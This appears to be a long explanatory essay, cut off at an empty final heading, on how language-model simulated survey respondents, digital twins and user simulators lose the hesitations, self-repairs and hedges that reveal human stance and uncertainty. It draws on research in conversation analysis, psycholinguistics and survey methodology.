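# What simulated respondents lose when language models stand in for human participants

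## What simulated respondents are and what they are meant to replace

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person would, in place of a human participant. Social scientists put survey questions to simulated respondents, companies try out products and messages on them, and AI developers have them play customers when testing a system.

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman whether she supports a new policy, and she says, "um, I guess I'd, well, probably support it". A language model given a description of her and the same question returns "Support".

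Her position is the same in both records, so a tally would count them alike, but only the first shows how she expressed it. "Um" is a filler, a sound or word that speakers produce while speech is delayed. She broke off after "I'd" and resumed with the weaker "probably", which is a self-repair (a speaker's interruption and correction of her own words). "I guess" and "probably" are hedges, which weaken a claim or the speaker's commitment to it. Fillers, self-repairs and hedges, or markers for short, may carry information about her stance, meaning the position she takes towards what she is saying, including how certain and how favourable she is. The word "Support" alone could come from a campaigner for the policy or from somebody who had never thought about it until the interviewer rang.

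A paper form would have lost most of this too, including every "um", although a web survey can log how long someone took to answer and whether she changed her answer. How much a simulation loses therefore depends partly on the human method it replaces. The loss is largest for interviews, focus groups and conversations with a product, because people would have talked in them.

### From a profile to an answer

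*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists three parts of the usual prompt: a description of a person or group, a stimulus such as a short scenario, and the questionnaire. The description, or profile, can contain a few demographic facts, a person's past survey answers or a whole interview. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote each profile as a first-person backstory, in which the speaker might say he is conservative, a strong Republican, white, male and young. They followed it with a sentence for the model to finish, such as "In 2016, I voted for".

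Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers get an answer out of these probabilities in two ways. They can sample, which means that software draws a continuation at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a second run may give a different answer. Or they can skip the draw and read off the probabilities of the permitted answers. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, set out the arithmetic for this. If *s* is the prompt and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the permitted answers, then answer *i* gets the share

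*p*ᵢ = P(*c*ᵢ | *s*) / *Z*, where *Z* = P(*c*₁ | *s*) + … + P(*c*ₖ | *s*).

Suppose the model puts 0.60 on "Support", 0.30 on "Oppose" and 0.10 on everything else it might write. *Z* is then 0.90, and the recorded result is 67% support and 33% opposition. Aher and colleagues call *Z* the validity rate. They reworded their prompts until it was close to 1 before looking at results, so that they could not tune the wording towards the finding they hoped for. That is good practice, but the discarded 0.10 includes any probability the model gives to answers like "it depends" or "um, I guess".

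Converting the model's probabilities into single votes can lose more information. Real voters had each reported one vote, so to compare simulated voters with them, Argyle and colleagues rounded each simulated voter's probability of voting Republican at 0.50. A backstory with a probability of 0.51 and one with a probability of 0.99 were both recorded as Republican votes.

Some researchers ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, which can give a very different result from asking for one answer at a time. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave option A all 200 times it was asked for one outcome, but when asked once to describe the distribution, it correctly put 70% on A and 30% on B. However, a described distribution is a forecast about a group and contains no individual respondents.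 Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that it yields individual records only after someone adds a rule for drawing them.

Many studies cannot observe a model's manner of answering because their instructions forbid anything beyond the answer itself. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a prompt that casts the model as a resident of Baltimore, lists that resident's profile and earlier answers, and asks for "the answer text only, no explanation". The instruction makes sense for a study that has to match answers to options by their labels, but it also means that the output cannot show whether the model would have hesitated where residents do.

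The method took shape within a few months. In 2022 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, the backstories of thousands of real participants in American surveys, and reported vote shares close to the human ones. That same year, Aher and colleagues reran four classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title. The largest model reproduced the known result in three of them, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believe they are giving electric shocks. The fourth asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, and most of the participants simulated by newer models gave exactly the right figure. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning named the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus*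 of economic theory, and proposed using it in the same way, by giving it resources and preferences, putting it in a situation and seeing what it does.

### Samples, twins and simulated users

A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that stands for a population. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" for a way to correct the mismatch between the electorate and the people whose writing fills a model's training data. They took backstories from a nationally representative survey and had the model supply only the answers. Their claim was about the sample's answers as a whole, and they did not expect each simulated answer to match that of the person behind the backstory.

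A digital twin is meant to stand in for one real person. Researchers build it from that person's data, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes its task as answering new questions as that person would. This takes far more material. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. The text ran to about 128,000 characters, and participants took an average of 145 minutes to supply it.

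A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an AI system under test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied user simulators in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulator receives a customer's goal and constraints, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes the customer's side of the conversation while the agent looks up records and changes bookings. Some simulators also rate the service afterward. Programs that simulate users are older than silicon samples, and Zhou and colleagues trace them back to rule-based and statistical models from the 2000s. Unlike a survey respondent, a simulated user has to react when the agent misunderstands.

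### Three uses, and the reasons for replacing people

Simulated respondents serve three main purposes, including preference elicitation and user simulation. Preference elicitation means finding out what people think, like or would choose. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes product teams that use simulated respondents to rank features, marketers who use them to pre-test messages, and policy analysts who use them to gauge how a population might react before committing money. Zhou and colleagues find user simulation in tests of agents for customer service, software engineering and clinical diagnosis.

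The remaining use is red-teaming, which means probing an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour before others encounter it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to American war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. A human red-teamer plays a malicious user, gets the model to produce harmful output, documents it and starts again. In the automated version, another language model writes the attacks.

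Simulated respondents are attractive because they are cheap and fast. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their first study, and Horton and colleagues ran all their experiments in minutes for what they call a trivial sum. This also makes large samples practical. In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked simulated respondents whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined six political outlooks with four price rises and collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in all. They still recommend using such experiments mainly as pilots and confirming the results with people.

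*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) collects more ambitious proposals to simulate elites and small minorities, field questionnaires too long for a human to finish, and survey people of the past. The groups that are hardest for researchers to reach are also the ones whose simulated answers are hard to check. Investors seem undeterred by this problem. Peng and colleagues mention that simile.ai, a digital-twin startup, raised $100 million.

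A different kind of reason for using simulated participants is to spare people from harm, and it matters most in red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues collect reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts, persistent guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among testers, even though the testers knew they were talking to a machine. Testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic, however, felt positive about the work. Pendse and colleagues propose better support for human testers. They think red-teaming depends largely on testers' own life experience and expertise. If they are right, using simulated testers protects people but finds fewer faults.

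### Valid for what?

In this field, a simulation is valid for a given use if it leads to conclusions close enough, for that use, to the ones people's answers would have led to. The same silicon sample can be valid for one use and not another. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) therefore asks for more evidence when the claim is stronger. Hullman and colleagues accept loosely validated simulations for exploring which study to run next, but not as the basis for confirming a hypothesis. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), would let a political party use simulated focus groups to brainstorm but not to decide on an alliance.

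A simulation may need to match at least five things: the average answer, the spread of answers, the relations between answers, each person's answer, and how they gave it.

Researchers check averages most, and these can be right by accident. Hou and Wang work through a case with two equally large groups, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other say yes, so the true figure is 50%. The simulation puts 70% of its profiles in the first group and also overstates agreement by ten percentage points in both groups. The resulting estimate is 52%, which looks excellent. Correcting the mix of profiles moves the estimate to 60%, because the two errors had been offsetting each other.

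An average doesn't show how much answers vary. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can mean that everybody chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5, and the difference would matter to a politician. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Most of the studies compared their results with human data, but fewer than half examined how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

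A simulation can get both of these right for every question and still lose the relations between answers, such as whether people who support the policy also trust the government. Suppose half a population says yes to each of two questions, and it is the same half both times. A model that answers the questions independently will reproduce 50% on each but show no connection between them. This can easily happen when each question is asked in a separate prompt with no record of earlier answers, because only the profile then links the answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several studies in which simulated publics failed to reproduce the correlations found among people.

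The test of a digital twin is how well it matches the individual, and raw accuracy overstates that match. Peng and colleagues score a twin by subtracting from 1 the distance between its answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person said 5 scores 0.83. Their twins averaged 0.75, but random answers averaged 0.63. A model can also keep its errors small by guessing near the middle of the scale for everyone, so *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error is not evidence of individualised behaviour.

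That leaves the "um", the restart and the "I guess". In a focus group it would include the silences and the embarrassment, which Novelli says synthetic voters fail to capture. Researchers appear to test this least often. Hou and Wang sorted 27 empirical reports by what they compared with human data, and a report could count more than once:

| What the report compared with human data | Reports |
| --- | --- |
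| Distribution of answers to single questions | 23 |
| Differences between subgroups | 19 |
| Estimates such as treatment effects | 7 |
| Individual answers | 6 |
| Joint structure of several answers | 5 |
| Validity of confidence intervals | 2 |

None of the six categories covers the manner of answering. A report in one of them could still have recorded it, so the table strongly suggests, but does not prove, that reports leave it out. Lin's checklist similarly requires researchers who simulate people to show that their measures are reliable and have the right internal structure, while evidence about the process behind a response is only "recommended". One exception is Centaur, a model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe its validation, in which its developers also tested it against human reaction times.

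Work on user simulators has gone further, probably because people's manner is easy to observe in conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on measures including politeness, expressions of uncertainty and reactions to an agent's mistakes. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) examines the use of "uh" and "um" in simulators built for spoken conversation.

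## Recorded conversation: what fillers, self-repairs and hedges signal

In a conversation that researchers taped in Britain between 1961 and 1976, a woman asked a man what he paid for a certain kind of work. He said "um", paused, said "well" and then "uh", fell silent for about three beats and apologised before answering, "I ought to know this, I think it's about one fifty an hour". He might have written only 1.50 on a questionnaire, but in speaking he also let her know that he had to search for the figure, did not fully trust it and felt he should have known it.

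*Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reprints the exchange for its fillers. British writers often spell "uh" and "um" as "er" and "erm". Other languages have their own fillers, such as "este" in Spanish and "ano" in Japanese.

His answer also contains two kinds of hedge, which *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982) distinguished in a study of doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit. "About" is an approximator, which makes the content less precise, so the sentence is still true if the rate is 1.45. "I think" is a shield, which leaves the figure unchanged but weakens the man's commitment to it. A speaker can also shield a claim by attributing it to someone else, as in "according to my accountant". *Hedging in different types of discourse* (Gribanova and Gaidukova) later applied the same scheme to interviews and political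 speeches.

Researchers who count hedges to measure doubt need to separate those that mark a figure as approximate from those that mark the speaker as unsure. A respondent who says she spends "about 20 hours a week" online may be entirely sure that 20 is close, while one who says "20, I think" may not be.

### The parts of a self-repair

*Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) analysed 959 spontaneous repairs and found that speakers usually break off promptly once they notice trouble, although they tend to finish a word that was correct. *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech* (Levelt, 1984) analyses a typical case, in which somebody describing a pattern of coloured dots says "right of pink is a black, er a blue point".

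Shriberg (2001), in *To 'errrr' is human*, names the parts of a self-repair. In "right of pink is a black er a blue point", the reparandum is "a black", the words that the speaker will replace. The interruption point comes straight after it, followed by an editing phase, which here contains "er" but could contain "I mean", a silence or nothing at all. The repair, "a blue", then replaces the reparandum. Tidying the transcript to "right of pink is a blue point" deletes the reparandum and the editing phase, and with them the evidence that the speaker first said "black".

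Speakers can break off well after the error. In a Dutch example from Van Wijk and Kempen (1987), the speaker says "over the grey sphere" and the next article before correcting this to "or right of the grey sphere a purple sphere", repeating the four words that followed the wrong one. The correction can also come with no audible hesitation, in which case a researcher who searches transcripts for "um" will not find it. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* reports on 1,525 repairs by callers to a radio talk show, many of whom began the correction sooner after breaking off than any existing model predicted. They must have planned it while they were still talking.

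It is harder to establish what a repair reveals about the speaker's opinion. Among Shriberg's telephone examples, one caller changes "any health cover-" to "any health insurance", which alters only the wording. Another says "it's", then switches to "I could get it where I work", so nobody can know what the first version would have been. Shriberg sorts disfluencies (her term for fillers, repetitions and repairs together) by their visible form because their cause is difficult or impossible to determine. Similarly, a survey respondent who starts to say "support" and ends with "probably support" may have weakened her view while speaking, or she may have held the weaker view all along and found the right word late.

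### Do "uh" and "um" announce a delay?

Clark and Fox Tree argue that the fillers "uh" and "um" are English words with meanings, and that speakers say "uh" to announce what they expect to be a minor delay and "um" to announce a major one. To do this, a speaker has to monitor the sentence being planned, notice that the next part will not be ready in time, estimate whether the delay will be minor or major, and choose the word.

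On this account, listeners infer doubt from "um" by asking why the speaker would announce a delay at that moment, and doubt is not part of the word's meaning. The inference varies with the situation. At the end of an interview about her application, one woman said that she now had to see "the uh", inviting her interviewer to speak, and he supplied the title of the person she was looking for. Other speakers use the same sound to keep somebody from interrupting. Since a word rarely has two opposite meanings, Clark and Fox Tree treat both messages as inferences from the announced delay.

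Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence is the London–Lund corpus, from which they took 170,000 words of face-to-face conversation among British adults, mostly academics. Most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded, and Clark and Fox Tree excluded those who did, which left 3,904 fillers. A further delay, either a silence or another filler, followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. The pauses averaged 0.68 beats after "um" and 0.25 after "uh", where the length of a beat depends on the speaker's pace.

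Pauses also followed "um" more often than "uh" when people talked without a partner. In messages left on answering machines, pauses followed 69% of "um"s and 33% of "uh"s. When 20 people retold a film about pear pickers, the figures were 90% and 76%. Nobody can interrupt an answering-machine message, so holding the floor cannot be the whole explanation.

The average pause lengths need some care, though. The shortest pause in the British transcripts counts as half a beat, so an average of 0.25 must include the many fillers that had no pause after them. Dividing each average by the share of fillers that a delay followed gives a rough length for the delays that did occur:

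0.68 / 0.61 ≈ 1.1 beats after "um", and 0.25 / 0.29 ≈ 0.9 beats after "uh".

Most of the difference therefore lies in how often a pause comes, and rather little in how long it lasts.

In 2005, Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal challenged the claim that "uh" and "um" signal delay, using six media interviews of Hillary Clinton. They measured pauses acoustically instead of relying on transcribers to judge them by ear. Most fillers had no silence after them. The silences after "um" were too short to count as major delays, and their lengths overlapped almost entirely with those after "uh". They concluded that neither filler could serve as a signal of delay.

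Six interviews that mostly feature one practised speaker are limited evidence, so Liberman (2014), in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, ran the comparison on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations with about 90,000 fillers. Silence followed "um" 74% of the time and "uh" 49% of the time, much as Clark and Fox Tree would expect. But when a silence did follow, its length had almost the same distribution after either word, which fits the rough calculation above.

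Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that a delay includes the time spent saying the filler as well as any silence. Saying "um" takes longer than saying "uh" (Liberman measured medians of 417 and 286 milliseconds). They also reanalysed the Clinton data and found average silences of 420 milliseconds after "um" and 340 after "uh". That difference is statistically reliable, but the two ranges overlap so much that it is hard to see how a listener could use 80 milliseconds on any one occasion.

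Clark and Fox Tree's better reply concerns where the silence falls. People pause freely between clauses, but a second of silence in the middle of a clause is disruptive. When they started from the silences instead of the fillers, and looked only at silences inside a phrase, they found that speakers had said "um" before 4% of the shortest and 21% of the longest. For "uh", the share rose from 4% to 10%. Liberman did not separate the two positions, so his result doesn't rule out this pattern.

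The same figures show that about seven in ten of the longest mid-phrase silences had no filler before them. Anyone who measures hesitation from a transcript that keeps "um" but leaves out pauses will therefore miss most of these silences.

### Signals, symptoms and what a listener can learn

A speaker produces a signal to tell a listener something, whereas a symptom is a by-product, like a cough. Clark and Fox Tree give two main reasons to think fillers are signals.

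Speakers seem to plan their fillers and to have some control over how often they use them. Before "uh", speakers often say "thee" where they would normally say "thuh", and run the words together as "thee-yuh", so they must have planned the "uh" before they began the word "the". Lecturers at Columbia University produced 5.18 fillers a minute in interviews but 3.23 in lectures, although they paused more when lecturing. American presidents' inaugural addresses from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um", but this is weaker evidence because presidents prepare those speeches in advance.

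Neither reason settles whether fillers are messages. People can stifle a yawn, so being able to control a sound doesn't make it a message. The pronunciation evidence is stronger, but it shows that speakers plan the filler, not that they intend a listener to learn from it. Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley, whose 2012 study Liberman quotes, found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue. If fillers were messages, one would expect more of them when someone is there to receive them. Corley and Oliver Stewart had earlier concluded that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitations, but that there is little evidence that speakers intend them. Clark and Fox Tree accept that studies of listeners cannot settle the question.

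A marker is diagnostic of a speaker's state of mind if speakers produce it more often when they are unsure, have misunderstood or will change their answer. An involuntary "um" can meet that test as well as a deliberate one, just as a doctor can learn from a cough that the patient didn't intend as a signal. Experiments have linked hesitation to what speakers know.

In telephone calls, the first word of a reply can also help predict a refusal. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) examined 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals. It classed 123 as acceptances and 72 as refusals, counting a reply as a refusal if it contained no acceptance. Refusals made up 37% of all replies, 67% of those that began with "um" (14 of 21) and 78% of those that began with "well". A listener could use these odds without judging what the speaker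 intended.

Intention matters when interpreting an answer without fillers. If people can hold back fillers when they want to seem competent, a fluent answer in a formal interview is weaker evidence of certainty than the same answer in casual conversation.

### Late and softened answers

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in detail, call an acceptance a preferred response and a refusal a dispreferred one. The terms refer to social norms, so a speaker may be glad to give a dispreferred response. Traditionally, analysts have found that preferred responses come quickly and in simple form, while dispreferred ones come late, with a preface, a qualification or an excuse.

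Listeners act on a delayed reply. In an exchange that Anita Pomerantz published in 1984, one speaker asked whether a place had a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the speaker added, "Nothing special?", and the other person said no. The questioner had taken the silence as a no and reworded the question so that "no" would be easy to say.

Kendrick and Torreira found this cue to be weaker than many analysts had supposed. Both acceptances and refusals most often began about a quarter of a second after the other person had finished. They differed only in the share of slow replies, with 25% of refusals and 9% of acceptances taking longer than about 700 milliseconds to reach their first word. More than a third of these slow replies were acceptances.

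Much of the delay was associated with how people phrased the answer. Kendrick and Torreira separated qualified acceptances from plain ones, and flat refusals (an explicit, unsoftened "no") from other refusals. A negative gap means the speaker began before the other person had finished.

| Kind of reply | Number | Most common gap before the first word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms |
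| Qualified acceptance | 36 | 500 ms |
| Softened or indirect refusal | 54 | 325 ms |
| Flat refusal | 18 | −50 ms |

The fastest replies were flat refusals and the slowest were half-hearted or conditional acceptances. These 36 qualified acceptances made up 29% of all acceptances, and a yes-or-no tally would count them with the plain ones. One came from Margy, who had asked Emma for help with bookkeeping. Emma offered to come later, after lunch. Margy took a full second to say "well", paused again, and then said "okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma didn't take this as agreement and asked whether the work had to be done now.

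Speakers can also hesitate and hedge when they are in no doubt. In a call that conversation analysts often cite, Rose invited Bea over for coffee that morning. Bea took a breath, began with "well", called the offer "awfully sweet" and said, "I don't think I can make it this morning". After an "uhm" and a short pause, she explained that she was running an advertisement in the paper and had to stay near the phone. "I don't think" has the form of a shield, but Bea gave a firm reason for staying at home, and nothing suggests that she was wondering whether to go. She was turning down a friend kindly, and a researcher who coded her hedge and filler as uncertainty would misread her.

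Bea conveyed a stance. According to the linguist John Du Bois, a speaker taking a stance simultaneously evaluates something, positions herself in relation to it, and aligns to a greater or lesser degree with the other person. Bea evaluated the invitation warmly, presented herself as unable rather than unwilling to accept, and stayed on good terms with Rose, all of which would have been lost with a bare "no".

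Even a full sound recording may miss part of a speaker's stance. *Gaze direction signals response preference in conversation* (Kendrick and Holler, 2017) analysed 184 answers to yes/no questions in conversations among groups of three friends or acquaintances wearing eye-tracking glasses. An answer counted as dispreferred if it went against the wording of the question, such as a "no" to "did you get it here?". Speakers looked away from the questioner during 82% of dispreferred answers and 40% of preferred ones.

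In one case a woman asked another, who had moved to a conservative part of the Netherlands, whether she had felt at home there. The second woman looked away and began to rub her lip before the question was over. The first woman stretched out her last word and then asked a milder question, whether the second could find a way to feel at home. The second woman quietly answered "not really".

Looking away is still a poor guide on its own. Only 50 of the 99 answers given with averted eyes were dispreferred, because preferred answers were twice as common overall. A steady gaze was more informative, since 74 of the 85 answers given with one were preferred. Some people looked away when giving a preferred answer because they were starting a long one.

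### How often people are disfluent, and with whom

Shriberg reports disfluency rates of under 1% of words in constrained speech to computers and roughly 5–10% in natural conversation. These rates include fillers, repetitions and repairs, but not hedges. In three collections of American speech, strangers chatting on the telephone produced about 6 disfluencies per 100 words, as did customers booking real trips with a human travel agent. People who spoke to a computer to solve made-up travel problems produced 0.8. The rate was almost the same with or without a practical task when people spoke to a person, but about one-seventh as high when they spoke to a computer.

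Nearly all of this gap came from fillers, repetitions and abandoned beginnings. Slips of the tongue and word replacements were about as frequent with the computer as with people. Shriberg suggests that the three types that became rarer may help speakers coordinate with a partner, which would support the view that fillers are signals. But the computer's users had to press a button before it recorded them, so they could plan a sentence before speaking. If fillers are only symptoms of planning trouble, the button would reduce them too. Shriberg notes that rates are higher when speakers have no such button.

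How often a realistic user simulator should say "um" or restart a sentence therefore depends on whether the person it replaces would have been talking to a machine or to people. A simulated customer of an automated booking service replaces someone talking to a machine. If that customer would have produced fewer than one "um" or restart per 100 words, a simulator that produces six will sound convincingly human but misrepresent how that customer would have spoken. Six per 100 would be ordinary for a simulated interviewee or focus-group member, who replaces someone talking to people.

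The old figure of 0.8 is not a safe target for current voice assistants, because it comes from a system with a record button and from users who had no real trip to book. Developers would do better to record people using the kind of system they want to test and compare the simulator with those people.

A fair comparison of disfluency rates also requires answers of similar length and format. Disfluencies cluster at the beginning of a sentence, where the speaker has the most left to plan, and they become more frequent as sentences get longer. A respondent who only has to say "support" has little opportunity to produce any, so a low rate in short answers can reflect the format of the question rather than the respondents' confidence.

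Disfluency varies even between human audiences. Clark and Fox Tree cite lecturers who used 3.68 fillers a minute with graduate students and 2.53 in their more formal lectures to undergraduates. In Shriberg's telephone data, men were more disfluent than women, mostly because they used more fillers, and both sexes were more disfluent when talking to a man. Shriberg wonders whether men hold the floor more and make their listeners wait, but warns that how the project recruited its callers might explain the difference.

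Differences between individuals are much larger. Some of Shriberg's callers were disfluent at about three times the average rate. The type of disfluency also varied. "Repeaters" said the same word again while they worked out what came next, whereas "deleters", who spoke faster, tended to abandon what they had begun to say and start again. The transcripts of two people who had the same amount of trouble could therefore look quite different.

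Clark and Fox Tree found that the 65 people who contributed more than 1,000 words each to the British recordings used between 1.2 and 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. The most frequent user said "uh" or "um" about once every 11 words, so one more before an answer means very little. The least frequent user averaged more than 800 words between fillers, so an "um" from that person would be worth asking about.

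## Experiments and survey interviews: hesitation as evidence of uncertainty

Most recordings of everyday talk provide no way to check how much a hesitant speaker knew. Psychologists have addressed this problem by asking people quiz questions and separately measuring how much they knew. Survey researchers then looked for the same signs of doubt in interviews. They call such evidence paradata, meaning data on how a person gave an answer. Paradata include fillers, self-repairs, response times, changed answers and glances away from the interviewer.

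### Hesitation and the feeling of knowing

In *On the course of answering questions* (1993), Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each in one-to-one conversation. Every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan and a delay probably meant that they were searching their memory. Clark and Fox Tree describe a student who, when asked to name the sport that awards the Stanley Cup, waited 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey".

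The students then went through the questions again and rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Finally, the students took a multiple-choice test that measured whether they did recognise the answers.

Students with a weaker feeling of knowing took longer to answer and used more fillers, rising intonation and face-saving comments. On average, answers began 2.23 seconds after the question when students used no filler, 2.65 seconds when they said "uh", and 8.83 seconds when they said "um".

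Replies such as "I don't know" followed the opposite pattern, coming faster when the feeling of knowing was weaker. Someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup can say so at once, while someone who almost remembers the answer will search for a while before giving up.

Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, repeated the experiment in Dutch with 20 students and staff at Tilburg University, and filmed their faces. The 800 replies comprised 704 answers and 96 non-answers. Speakers rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 7, with these averages:

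| Kind of reply | Without a filler | With a filler | Without a delay | With a delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 6.50 | 5.79 | 6.54 | 5.24 |
| Non-answer | 2.64 | 5.00 | 2.40 | 3.81 |

The pattern reverses for non-answers. People who say "um, I don't know" tend to think they would recognise the answer, so a researcher who treats every "um" as a sign of ignorance will misread them. However, the averages imply that only about 16 of the 96 non-answers contained a filler.

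Even for answers, a filler is a weak sign of doubt. People who said "uh" or "um" gave an average rating of 5.79 out of 7, so they were mostly still fairly confident. Swerts and colleagues also counted the vocal and facial cues in each answer, including raised eyebrows and odd expressions. This count correlated with the feeling of knowing at −0.42, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ratings. A simulated speaker who said "um" only when in real doubt would be much easier to read than these people.

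The ratings are also limited because they record whether speakers expected to recognise the right answer, not how sure they were of the answer they had just given. The two are related, since the average rating was 6.55 after correct answers and 5.29 after wrong ones. But people who gave a wrong answer still tended to think they would recognise the right one.

### Judging what someone else knows

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice these cues. They repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, then played the recorded replies to other people and asked them to judge how much the speaker knew. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or with rising intonation, but higher ratings to non-answers that came late, so they had allowed for the reversal.

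Late answers might also have sounded less confident in other ways, so Brennan and Williams edited recordings to make replies come after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after the short wait and non-answers higher after the long one, which shows that the delay itself affected their judgement. A filler in the gap lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of non-answers more than silence did. Brennan and Williams found no sign that "uh" and "um" differed in meaning, even though Smith and Clark's students had taken over three times as long to answer when they said "um".

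Swerts and colleagues measured how well observers can tell the difference. They chose 60 replies, half from cases where the speaker had a strong feeling of knowing and half from cases where it was weak. Of 120 students, a third heard the replies, a third watched them in silence and a third had both sound and picture. They rated each speaker's certainty or knowledge from 1 to 7:

| What observers had | Average rating when the speaker's feeling was strong | Average rating when it was weak |
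| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 |
| Both | 5.05 | 2.37 |

Sound was more useful than the picture, and the two together were best. But these figures overstate how well people would do in an ordinary conversation. The clips came only from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings, so observers never had to judge somebody who was moderately sure.

Speakers also differ in how much uncertainty they reveal. Krahmer and Swerts (2004), in *Signaling and detecting uncertainty in audiovisual speech by children and adults*, found that adults used more fillers, rising intonation and smiles, among other cues, when they were unsure. In children aged seven and eight, the differences between sure and unsure answers were smaller, and were statistically reliable only for delays, eyebrow movements and odd expressions. A simulated child that said "um" whenever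 it was unsure, as an adult might, would probably misrepresent children.

Outside the laboratory, listeners' judgements can disadvantage the speaker. Brosy, Bangerter and Mayor (2016), in *Disfluent Responses to Job Interview Questions and What They Entail*, studied 62 applicants for a research assistant job. The interviewer asked each applicant for four examples of past behaviour, such as a time they had persuaded someone. Applicants had to choose between taking time to find a suitable story and saying something less suitable at once. Longer delays predicted inappropriate first responses and lower hiring recommendations. Applicants who know this have a reason to start talking before they are ready.

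### Misunderstanding a survey question

Quiz questions usually have an agreed meaning, but a survey respondent may hesitate because they don't know what the question covers. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (2005) describes a telephone interview in which the respondent was asked whether they had done any work for pay in the previous week. The respondent said "eh", then "well", and explained that they were still getting paid but school was out. The interviewer had been trained to leave the meaning to respondents, so she said "it's your call" and took the reply as a yes, although it should have been a no by the survey's definition.

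In 2004, Schober and Bloom investigated whether signs like these reliably accompany a need for clarification. In 42 laboratory telephone interviews, respondents answered from fictional scenarios so that the researchers knew the correct answers. For a question about buying household furniture, the scenario was a shop receipt. A receipt for an end table made the answer obvious, but with a receipt for a floor lamp, the answer depended on whether the survey counted lamps as furniture.

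In half the interviews the interviewer could not explain anything, and in the other half the researchers encouraged clarification. Schober and Bloom looked at the first thing respondents said after each question. In the complicated cases, respondents paused longer and were more likely to say "uh" or "um", to repair what they were saying, or to describe their circumstances ("I bought a floor lamp") instead of answering yes or no. A simulation that permits only the listed options can easily lose these descriptions.

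However, people can misunderstand a question without feeling any doubt. In a related experiment, respondents answered 28% of complicated cases correctly when interviewers could not explain the terms, and 87% when interviewers could volunteer explanations in their own words. In the second group, respondents asked for an explanation in only 47% of the complicated cases, and interviewers gave the rest of the explanations without being asked.

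Ordinary words cause the same trouble in real surveys. Conrad and Schober describe a study in which 125 New Yorkers were asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some counted cigars or marijuana, and others left out cigarettes they had only puffed or not bought. These differences sent 10% of respondents to the wrong part of the questionnaire, as smokers or as non-smokers. Respondents who are sure what "cigarette" means have no reason to hesitate, even when their interpretation leads them to a wrong answer.

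It also matters how often the problem arises. Half of the laboratory cases were complicated, but in a national telephone sample of 227 people, only about 11% of cases seemed to be. Suppose respondents hesitate in 60% of complicated cases and 40% of simple ones. If half the cases are complicated, a hesitation means a 60% chance that the respondent needs help. If 11% are complicated, the chance is

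(0.11 × 0.60) / (0.11 × 0.60 + 0.89 × 0.40) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

The same hesitation is therefore much weaker evidence in an ordinary survey than in these experiments.

### Do hesitant answers change?

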